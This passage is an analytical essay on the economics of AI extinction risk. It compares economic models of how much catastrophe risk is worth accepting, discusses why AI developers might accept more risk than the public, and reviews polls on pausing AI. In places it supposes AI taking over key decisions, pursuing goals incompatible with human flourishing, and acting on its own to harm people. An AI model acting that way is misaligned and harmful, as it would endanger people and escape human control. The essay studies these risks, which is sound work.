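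The result still holds if people care more about the distant future. For the case of infinite consumption, Jones lowered the discount rate until later generations counted almost as much as the present one. Without health benefits, the cutoff at γ = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now counted as a larger loss. With the death rate halved, the cutoff rose from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. So two people who care deeply about later generations could reach opposite conclusions if they expect different medical benefits from AI.

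### Why another model gives much lower cutoffs

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If the planner doesn't build it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no threat. If the planner does, AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth. Then either the AI's goals prove incompatible with human flourishing and everyone dies immediately, or consumption grows much faster forever. With the future discounted at 3% a year, the planner's cutoffs are as follows.

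| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner regard γ = 1.5 as realistic. On that view, nobody should build transformative AI unless it is almost perfectly safe. (One sentence of their paper gives the cutoff for this γ at 30% growth as 0.0028%, but their table and later discussion give 0.28%.)

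The cutoff falls by a factor of about 160 between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, and much of this drop comes from the scale on which the model measures wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner score both death and life at the minimum consumption needed to survive as zero. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 2, people at that level already have 99.998% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could give them, so even a tiny risk of death outweighs everything AI could add. A year of life would then be worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American, whereas Jones puts it at six times a year's consumption.

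Fitting the same formula to his figure of six gives very different cutoffs for 30% growth, about 59% at γ = 1, 16% at γ = 1.5 and 8% at γ = 2. The cutoff still falls as γ rises, but the figures with several zeros after the decimal point don't show what real people would accept, because those figures would follow only if people valued their lives thousands of times more highly than their behaviour suggests.

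The row for 30% growth also gives a reason to doubt that many people have a γ as low as 1. In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI takes over, consumption grows by 30% a year, and then humanity is certain to die out on a known date. The planner accepts this bargain if extinction is at least 42 years away with γ = 1, or at least 196 years away with γ = 1.5. The 3% discount rate is partly responsible, since it makes wellbeing 42 years from now count for less than a third as much as wellbeing today. Still, most people with young children would surely refuse the 42-year bargain, however rich it made them.

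### Working back from a choice

A developer might believe that AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone at once and still go ahead. Amodei once gave the same percentage, but he does not necessarily fit this description, because his figure covered more than extinction and he has called 25% too high. The hypothetical case shows how much an observer could learn from a decision to proceed.

In Growiec and Prettner's table, going ahead at a 25% risk is consistent with γ = 1 if the developer expects 20% growth, where the cutoff is 35%, but not if it expects 10% growth, where the cutoff is 20%. At γ = 1.5, the highest cutoff is about 0.3% across all the growth and discount rates they tried. Even if their formula is refitted to Jones's value of life, infinite growth would justify a risk of only about 19% at γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate. In Jones's model of a single gamble, with 10% growth and no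 health benefits, accepting a 25% risk requires a γ of about 1.1 or less.

Most estimates of γ are higher than that, so the developer looks unusually tolerant of risk. Jones raised the possibility that AI entrepreneurs are unusually risk-tolerant when he spoke to Stanford's business school for a 2024 article, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, which the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research republished. But the inference holds only if the developer accepts the model's other assumptions.

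If the developer expects AI to halve the death rate, a 25% risk is acceptable at γ = 3, according to Jones's table, so a person who is much more cautious about money than most would make the same choice as a person with log utility. An observer who sees only the decision can't tell whether γ is 1.1 or 3. Health benefits much smaller than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's main example could also make up for the risk. He considers a case in which AI raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, and finds that launching it lengthens the average life as long as the risk is below about a third. By the same arithmetic, 14 extra years would make up for a 25% risk.

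Patience can also lead someone to accept a higher risk. In Growiec and Prettner's table, someone with γ = 1 who expects 10% growth refuses a 25% risk at a discount rate of 3% but accepts it at 1%, where the cutoff, the highest acceptable risk, is 40%. In this model extinction comes immediately or never, so a patient person has more to gain from the years of growth that follow a success. A developer may also value things outside the model, such as scientific knowledge or the survival of AI systems as humanity's successors. Each of these would raise the cutoff without increasing the developer's appetite for risk.

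The models also assume that if a developer refuses to proceed, no one builds dangerous AI. A developer who expects less careful rivals to build it anyway might go ahead even if its cutoff for acceptable risk is very low.

The decision to proceed at a 25% risk of catastrophe is inconsistent only with a developer holding all of certain views at once. These are that the 25% estimate is right, that their own coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) is 1.5 or more, that AI will bring nothing except higher consumption, that the future should be discounted at a normal rate, and that refusing to proceed would make everyone safe. Asking developers which of these they reject would be more informative than inferring from their continued work that they love danger.

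A person who would accept a high risk of extinction isn't necessarily indifferent to it. With γ = 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if there were no alternative, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% chance. In Jones's paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, the ideal amount averages more than 8% of GDP a year for about a decade, even though he assumes a risk of only 0 to 2% and counts only people already alive. But developers who spend little on safety aren't necessarily indifferent either, since the ideal amount is zero in about a third of his simulations, where the risk is tiny or the money would do little to reduce it.

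Actual spending is far lower. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while developers spent billions on making AI more capable. Safety spending has certainly grown since then, but it would have to grow by a factor of thousands to reach even 1% of world output. Competition and incentives explain this gap better than a high tolerance for risk, since even the planner with γ = 1 would want to close it. A company that pays for extra safety bears the whole cost, while nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company, so it may spend too little even if its leaders are cautious.

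### Rich developers and poor bystanders

An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so in Jones's model poor people should be more willing to gamble on growth. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption. They would switch the AI on even at a 2% annual risk, which the average American would refuse. A person who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption and should refuse even a 1% annual risk.

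This makes it harder to explain why wealthy developers are willing to proceed. Even with γ = 1, the least risk-averse case in his first model, a person should refuse to start once they consume 55 times the American average, or about $2.2 million a year. The founders of the leading AI companies can presumably afford that, so if they considered only their own consumption, they should be among the people most eager to stop.

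Developers may have other motives. A founder could expect to become rich much faster than everyone else, although with γ = 2 or more this would make little difference to someone who already has almost everything money can buy. The value of extra fame and influence may fall more slowly than the value of extra consumption. A founder may also be thinking about other people. Most of humanity consumes far less than the average American, so a developer who weighed the gamble on their behalf would accept a higher risk than one who weighed it for Californians. That motive would be generous, but the developer would be relying on a formula to determine what poor people want.

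The formula also fails for the very poor. At γ = 2, it gives a negative score to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or roughly $5,700 a year, which implies that their lives are worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones acknowledges this problem in a note, pointing out that a year of life should not be worth less than the year's consumption, because people have to be alive to consume anything. The claim that poorer people should accept more risk is plausible for moderate differences in income, but the model can't be used to determine how much risk the poorest should accept.

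### What the coefficient leaves out

Economists estimate γ from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time. Nobody has observed a choice about human extinction, and people who are careful with their savings might be more or less cautious about extinction. Growiec and Prettner call applying the coefficient to extinction risk "uncharted territory". They add that people may tolerate a risk to their own lives more readily than a risk to everyone's, since families and societies can recover from individual deaths by having children. If so, a cutoff based on how people treat risks to their own lives will be too high.

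A related problem is that every cutoff depends on how much better life today is than death. Setting death at zero is harmless, since any number would do, but the two models disagree enormously about how far above zero life today stands. Jones's answer at least has some evidence behind it, but the $10 million value of a life comes mostly from what people pay to avoid very small risks, for example by choosing a safer job or car. As Jones explains, that value implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. At the same rate, avoiding a 25% risk would be worth $2.5 million, or more than 60 years of average American consumption. Few people could pay that much, and studies of car buyers can't establish whether people would regard $2.5 million as fair compensation for taking a 25% risk.

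Scoring extinction as zero also leaves out losses beyond people's wellbeing, such as the end of what they have built. Counting those losses would lower the cutoff at every value of γ.

### A limit stated in advance

Asking people directly for their cutoff avoids most of these difficulties. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of up to 2% is one of the few public answers from anyone who has worked at a frontier developer. He was trading safety for knowledge, so his number could not have been predicted from any value of γ. It happens to be close to Jones's cutoff for a person with γ = 3 who expects 10% growth.

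A stated limit also lets other people check whether the person is keeping to it. One reader told Aaronson that his position was inconsistent, because nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%. If the reader was right, Aaronson's own limit implied that he should want to stop. Aaronson himself put the extinction risk from the race to build generative AI at about 2%, which was also his limit. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

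## Why builders may accept more risk than other people

Few developers have stated a limit on the risk they would accept, as Aaronson did, so nobody can directly compare their limits with the public's. But the people who build frontier AI could come to differ from everyone else without anyone intending it. Some of the processes that might cause this affect how dangerous builders think AI is, and others affect how much danger they will accept.

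### Who joins and who leaves

Someone who thinks a company's work is too dangerous can turn down a job there or resign, as Coxon did. Suppose a third of all qualified engineers put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, a third at 5% and a third at 20%. In each group, the highest risk that engineers would accept is 2% for half of them and 10% for the other half. If engineers join only when their estimate is below their limit, half of them join. Those who join estimate the risk at 2.3% on average, compared with 8.7% for all the engineers, and their average limit is 7.3% rather than 6%. They therefore tend to see less risk and accept more of it than engineers overall, though in this example the difference in their estimates is much larger.

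In the example, everyone who joins despite estimating a 5% risk has the higher cutoff. If real people decided this way, the most worried employees would also be unusually willing to accept risk.

Real employees have other reasons for joining, and some hope to make a technology that worries them safer. Several have quit publicly over safety, according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, but many more have stayed. On 28 July 2026 the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of people who had signed that month's letter on slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic supplied almost half the signatures although Google is far larger, so either Anthropic attracts worried people or its staff feel freer to sign.

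Selection may also work differently for a company's leaders and its staff. Commenters on the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* discuss a claim that most staff don't take their leaders' warnings about extinction seriously, but they offer no data. If the claim is right, many employees work on AI because they think the risk is low, and only their leaders need some other reason to go ahead.

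*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Frontier AI companies may hire mostly from the rest, but nobody seems to have compared the people who accept their offers with the people who decline.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people who enter a risky business can be unrepresentative of those who could have entered. Sefton and Sisak let participants choose between a safe option and a market where they competed by investing. When payoffs depended only on how much the others invested, participants divided between the two options so that both paid about the same. When luck also affected payoffs, too many people entered and they invested too much, so they earned less than those who stayed out. Either overconfidence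 or a taste for gambling could produce this result. In an ordinary market, the entrants bear most of the loss themselves.

### When any one developer can act alone

The most favourable judgement of an action can prevail even without selection. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can act without the others' agreement. They assume that everyone wants only what is best for all, and that each member judges the action's value with some random error. The group will still act too often, because the member who judges the action most favourably decides for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

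Suppose that training a certain model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer's judgement of that value contains an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer wrongly favours the project if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 25% of the time (25.2%, to be more exact). If *p* is this probability and *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

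1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For five developers this is 77%, and for ten it is 95%. The developers are right on average, and none of them is selfish or reckless. The curse arises entirely from the developers' beliefs, so it would occur even if every developer had exactly the public's attitude to risk.

AI developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably related. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five wrongly goes ahead falls from 77% to about 57%. If all five make exactly the same error, it falls to 25%, as if there were only one developer. But shared errors make it harder for developers to correct each other. A majority of five independent developers would wrongly approve the project about 11% of the time, compared with 25% if they all made the same error.

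The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas Amodei argues that Anthropic's participation makes catastrophe less likely. The curse also does no harm when a project is worthwhile, because then it is good that somebody goes ahead. So the curse means that one developer's decision to build advanced AI is weak evidence that building it is wise, but it doesn't show that building it is a mistake.

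Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Developers could share their data and reasoning to try to reach agreement. If they still disagree, each could assume its own judgement is the most favourable in the group and require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, a lone developer should act on any positive estimate, but each of two developers should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

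Developers could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, would remove the bias towards acting. A majority vote is better because it also reduces the effect of individual errors. American microbiologists took a related approach in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

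Selection skews a vote among the people who are able to act, because it excludes anyone who judged the project harmful and therefore never acquired the means to carry it out. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated that danger. A vote among the scientists who remained would have excluded him. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that there may also be moral grounds for including everyone the decision affects.

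The curse can also work in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something the others want. For example, if a voluntary pause in AI development lasts only while every developer takes part, the developer who thinks worst of the pause can end it. If each country makes its own rules, the most permissive one may decide for the rest.

One objection to this deference is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, but allow that past societies may have been so conformist that some unilateral action did them good.

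### When developers agree about the odds

The developer most willing to proceed can determine the outcome even when nobody has misjudged the risk. Suppose five developers all put the risk of extinction at 10%, and the highest risks they would accept are 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 20%. Four of them refuse and the fifth goes ahead, so everyone on Earth bears a 10% risk. The fifth would still go ahead if all five put the risk at 19%.

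In this version of the problem, the developers differ in their attitudes, so some of the remedies fail. Sharing data won't help, because they already agree on the risk. If the fifth developer minds the danger less or values the benefits more, learning that it is the boldest gives it no reason to doubt its judgement. A vote would still work, since four of the five are against.

The average cutoff in this example is 7.2%. If the public's average were 5%, the developers as a group would be only slightly bolder than the public, but the public would face a risk twice its own limit. Persuading any of the four cautious developers to leave the field would not change that risk. When any developer can act alone, the boldest matters more than the typical one, but most research on risk attitudes reports averages.

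### Whether founders like risk

The nearest evidence about the heads of AI companies comes from studies of entrepreneurs. *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. When asked how willing they were to take risks, entrepreneurs gave themselves the highest ratings, followed by managers and then employees.

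The participants also chose between a 50% chance of €300 and a guaranteed payment that rose in steps from €25 to €250, knowing that some of them would receive real money. On average, entrepreneurs and managers both treated the gamble as worth €125 to €150, while employees treated it as worth €100 to €125.

Entrepreneurs were less averse to losses than managers or employees. Koudstaal and colleagues offered participants a coin flip in which they would either win €6 or lose between €1 and €10. For the average entrepreneur, a loss of €1 weighed as much as a gain of €1.11, compared with €1.18 for managers and €1.23 for employees. These differences are small, but attitudes to loss may be especially relevant to AI, because a rich founder who risks extinction has a great deal to lose.

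These results don't belong in the extinction models. The choices about €300 imply an average γ (the risk aversion coefficient) below 0.4 even for employees. In Jones's model, someone with a γ that low would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, which can't be true of the average Dutch employee. People who gamble freely with a few hundred euros may be far more careful with their lives.

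Koudstaal's entrepreneurs also ran mostly small firms, and 43% had at most one employee. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, studied a group closer to AI developers, 999 people who worked in shared offices for innovative companies in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis. The researchers asked them how willing they were to take risks and offered each person a choice between a $5 gift card and entry in a lottery for a $2,000 one. The lottery entry was worth only $2 on average, so choosing it meant gambling at poor odds.

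Kerr and colleagues measured risk tolerance relative to employees who had never filed a patent. Depending on the measure, founders were 22 to 41% more tolerant of risk, hired chief executives and other leaders were 13 to 24% more tolerant, and employees with patents were 5 to 16% more tolerant. The gap between founders and hired leaders was smallest for the lottery, so founders may partly be describing themselves as they think founders should be. The survey also can't show whether risk-tolerant people start companies or starting a company makes people more tolerant of risk.

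*Exploring Entrepreneurship with Experimental Economics* (Cooper and Saral, 2023) reviews experiments that used real money, which had mixed results. Four, including one with 700 owners of fairly successful Chinese businesses, found no difference in risk tolerance between entrepreneurs and other people. Three, including Koudstaal's, found entrepreneurs more tolerant of risk than at least one comparison group. Some of the experiments that found no difference had recruited their comparison groups at an entrepreneurship trade fair or from entrepreneurship classes, which may have hidden a real difference.

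Meta-analyses haven't settled the question either. Stewart and Roth pooled 12 studies in 2001 and concluded that entrepreneurs are more willing to take risks than managers. Miner and Raju analysed 14 further studies in 2004 and thought the matter unresolved. *The Myth of the Risk-Tolerant Entrepreneur* (2004) found that Americans who were starting businesses were more risk-averse than people who were not.

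Cautious people may start risky companies because they believe the risk is low. Busenitz (1999), in *Entrepreneurial Risk and Strategic Decision Making*, argues that entrepreneurs rely more on mental shortcuts and so see less risk in a given decision. An AI founder like this would be no more willing to accept danger than anyone else, but would underestimate it. This doesn't fit Amodei or Musk very well, since both have publicly given high estimates of the danger.

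The few founders who end up running frontier developers may also be more tolerant of risk than the average founder. If 1,000 cautious founders build steady small businesses and 1,000 bold ones each take a one-in-500 chance of building a giant company, about two giants will result, all run by bold founders. Kerr and colleagues found signs of greater risk tolerance among leaders whose companies had raised more than $250,000 in venture funding. They caution that their survey could reach only companies that had survived.

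### Differences between demographic groups

Most of the best-known AI leaders are men, and research on risk perception has repeatedly found that some men see less danger than other people do. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) surveyed 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans. White men rated environmental health risks as much smaller and more acceptable than everyone else did. Non-white men and women gave very similar ratings, which makes a purely biological explanation unlikely.

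*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) reports that the difference in the earlier survey came mainly from about 30% of the white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. Finucane and colleagues analysed a later national survey and found a more complicated pattern.

The "white male effect" also depends on which dangers a survey covers. Researchers at the Cultural Cognition Project linked it to white men who favour hierarchy and individual freedom, and who tend to dismiss a danger when it would discredit activities important to their identity. *Checking in on the "white male effect" for risk perception*, the project's 2012 post about later studies, predicts that the same men will worry about high taxes on business. The project argues that men look generally more tolerant of risk only if researchers leave out the dangers that frighten this group.

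This theory might help explain why a developer considers talk of extinction absurd, since building AI is central to that developer's identity. It explains less about a chief executive who puts the danger at 25% and keeps building. The surveys cover ordinary citizens' views of familiar hazards, so they can't establish how any particular founder regards AI.

### Risking other people's lives

A developer chooses for billions of other people as well as for itself, and people might be less careful when others bear the consequences. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, but the results varied with the kind of decision. People took more risks for others than for themselves in matters of personal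 relationships, but fewer in medical decisions. With money, they took more risks for others when the decision involved potential gains and fewer when it involved potential losses.

Later experiments don't all fit this pattern. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that people choosing between possible monetary gains were more cautious for others than for themselves, but only if they had learned the odds from experience. The difference disappeared when the experimenters also described the odds to them. People know about human extinction only from description, since nobody has experienced it.

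*Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that averaging across participants could hide two opposite effects. Cautious participants took more risks for a stranger than for themselves, while risk-seeking participants took fewer, and neither group changed its behaviour when choosing for a friend. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* similarly reports that people deciding for others as a neutral party come closer to judging a gamble by its average outcome. If this applied to AI, risk-seeking founders would take fewer risks with humanity than with their own lives, and cautious founders would take more.

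Research on how people take risks on behalf of others may not apply to AI developers. The participants usually did not share the outcome, whereas developers would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. Developers are also not neutral, because they expect to gain money and influence if they succeed.

### Claims about AI chiefs

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner write that a few political leaders or heads of frontier developers will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI. They say that these people's public appearances and life histories "would suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". If such people choose for everyone, humanity will act as though it were much less risk-averse than the median person, or even risk-seeking. They treat their results for low risk aversion (γ ≤ 1) as partly accounting for this.

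The point about who decides is sound, and it matches the example in which the developer with a 20% cutoff sets the risk for everyone. The description of these people's attitudes is a guess. Expected medical benefits or fear of rivals could explain a decision to continue equally well, and Growiec and Prettner mention that competition may force leaders to continue. A history of bold business decisions is also weak evidence, because the person was risking money and reputation, and because journalists rarely write about founders whose bold decisions failed.

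No published study seems to have measured the risk attitudes of the people who build frontier AI, and Field's survey was about beliefs. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public the same questions about a related subject, AI that might have experiences of its own. On average, the public leaned slightly towards agreeing that developers should never build it, and AI researchers disagreed. The public also more strongly supported introducing safeguards now. But such answers can't show whether the groups differ in their beliefs, values or willingness to take risks.

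A study could separate risk appetite from beliefs about AI by asking developers and members of the public to make the same assumptions. Everyone would assume a 10% chance of extinction, a stated increase in wealth and lifespan if AI succeeds, and a guarantee that nobody else will build it if they refuse. The researchers would then vary the 10% until each person switched from accepting to refusing. If developers and the public switched at about the same point, their disagreement in real life would have to come mostly from beliefs. If developers still accepted more risk, questions about later generations, scientific knowledge and gambles with real money could help show why.

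The sample would have to include leaders and staff at AI companies, people who had resigned from those companies or declined their offers, and engineers at companies that don't build AI. Following new recruits at AI companies for several years would help separate the effect of selection from the effect of working there. The results should show how much more risk the boldest respondents would accept than the rest, and whether those respondents have the power to approve a training run.

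Surveying ordinary employees looks feasible. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has designed an anonymous survey for staff at six frontier developers, with a way to check that respondents work there. Chief executives would be harder to include because there are so few that anonymity would offer little protection, and a candid answer could be used in a lawsuit.

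## How much risk the public says it would accept

Researchers in Australia have come closer to measuring the public's cutoffs than anyone has to measuring developers'. For the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), they offered 933 Australians explicit trade-offs between advanced AI and a stated chance of catastrophe. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the results.

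### Trade-offs put to Australians

Almost all respondents (94%) expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Most (80%) supported postponing advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. About half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life.

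Only the question about a 1% risk comes close to measuring the highest risk people would accept. The question about delay compares two levels of risk. Someone who would rather wait for a 0.5% risk might still accept 5% if waiting were impossible, or might think even 0.5% is too high.

The support for a delay is hard to justify by Bostrom's way of counting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the ten years. Cutting the chance of extinction by 4.5 percentage points would save, on average, 360 million of the eight billion people alive today. If superintelligence could prevent more than about 58% of ordinary deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Noetel doesn't mention anyone telling the respondents this, and many of them probably imagined benefits smaller than a cure for ageing. People who care about later generations would also have a reason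 to wait.

The 1% question did mention large benefits, and half the respondents still refused. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a person with 40 years left who takes the bargain has a 1% chance of dying at once and a 99% chance of living another 60 years, so they would live 59.4 more years on average instead of 40. Some of those who refused may have been thinking of their descendants, or may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. Others may have objected to anyone making such a bargain with everybody's lives. Better evidence of the benefits might persuade the people who doubted them, but it wouldn't address the objection to risking everybody's lives.

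The other half did not refuse, but Noetel doesn't report how much risk they would have taken or how many of them were unsure. The highest risk they would accept could be 1% or 30%, and the difference would greatly change an average for the whole sample. A developer could fairly point out that Australians are about evenly divided on a 1% risk, at least when the benefits are certain.

### Whether AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying

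Noetel also writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation. He puts a passenger's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and aviation's death toll at about 150 people a year. For AI, he cites forecasters who estimate a 2 to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The per-flight risk can't be compared directly with that estimate, which covers the whole world over 75 years.

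The figure of 4,000 seems to be a ratio of annual deaths. Noetel likens the danger from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each aircraft, that makes roughly 600,000 deaths a year, which is 4,000 times 150. Both numbers are expected deaths worldwide in a year.

Over the 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. A 2% chance of catastrophe produces that average only if the catastrophe would kill about 2.25 billion people. Noetel doesn't state a death toll for the catastrophe, and the comparison with aviation depends on it. At a 2% chance, AI would be about 1,400 times as deadly as aviation if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and about 14,000 times as deadly if it killed everyone.

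For an individual, 600,000 deaths a year means an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000, roughly the same as taking six flights a day. But the comparison to daily crashes suggests a steady loss of life, whereas the forecast is a 98% chance that none of these deaths happen and a 2% chance that an enormous number do. People who dislike one large disaster more than many small ones would think the comparison understates the danger of AI.

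If the aviation standard applied to extinction, an average of 150 deaths a year until 2100 would allow only about a 1 in 700,000 chance of extinction. The respondents can't all have meant that, since 94% wanted aviation-level safety and about half did not refuse the 1% bargain, so at least about 44% must have given both answers. They were probably thinking of everyday AI products when they answered the aviation question, or they were willing to relax the standard for a large enough benefit.

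### What Americans said in September 2026

American pollsters questioned many more people in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, but they asked about AI in broader terms and gave no odds. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. When respondents chose between two views, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted developers to continue because of the benefits.

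Harris and Trump voters differed more about a pause than about how dangerous AI is. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters favoured a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's. Another 40% of Trump's voters wanted developers to continue. Overall, 22% of respondents thought AI posed a very small risk to humanity or none.

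CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though many were optimistic about scientific advances.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said that companies should slow down. 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question included a drawback, but slower development is a mild one for people who already think that development is too fast.

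In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot. 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). Many of those calling for caution may therefore have had crime, war or surveillance in mind.

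AP-NORC published another poll on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In it, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation.

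### How much the wording matters

Between about a fifth and nearly two-thirds of poll respondents support halting AI development, depending largely on the alternatives they are offered. The lowest figure and one of the highest both come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that also runs polls. Another high figure comes from a second advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute (2025).

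| Source | Date | What respondents chose between | Support for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | A pause to reduce the risks, or continued development for the benefits | 48% |
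| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | A ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey fell by two-thirds when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. Many of them had evidently backed the ban because they opposed having no regulation. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Taken literally, that would mean a halt whenever control was missing, but only 21% preferred a ban to standards. Some voters presumably assumed that standards would ensure control, but Hubinger has written that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

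People can also support two policies at once. Nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both. An advocate of either policy could accurately quote only the result that favors it.

Mentioning China can also have a large effect on the answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 with a question that gave caution a greater downside, asking whether light regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China become the world leader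 in AI. Light regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules were for 33%, and 23% were unsure. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% put safety before innovation. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) points out that this leaves it unclear how people would rank safety against competition with China.

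A researcher who worked on an earlier round of the Australian survey raised the same problem in a discussion of *Australians are concerned about AI risks*. He did not know whether people would have answered differently if the questions had made clearer what they would lose by putting safety first. The 2025 survey improved on this by naming some benefits and a length of delay, but the choice was still hypothetical, and people who refused the 1% bargain did not actually give up 20 years of life.

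Many respondents also know little about the subject. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked Americans whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, 5% said yes, 37% said no and 54% said they didn't know enough to say. Pollsters can address this by informing people first. A questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts fear uncontrollable AI and others consider the fear exaggerated. But respondents then react to the pollster's summary of the debate, and small changes to it might affect their answers as much as changes to the question.

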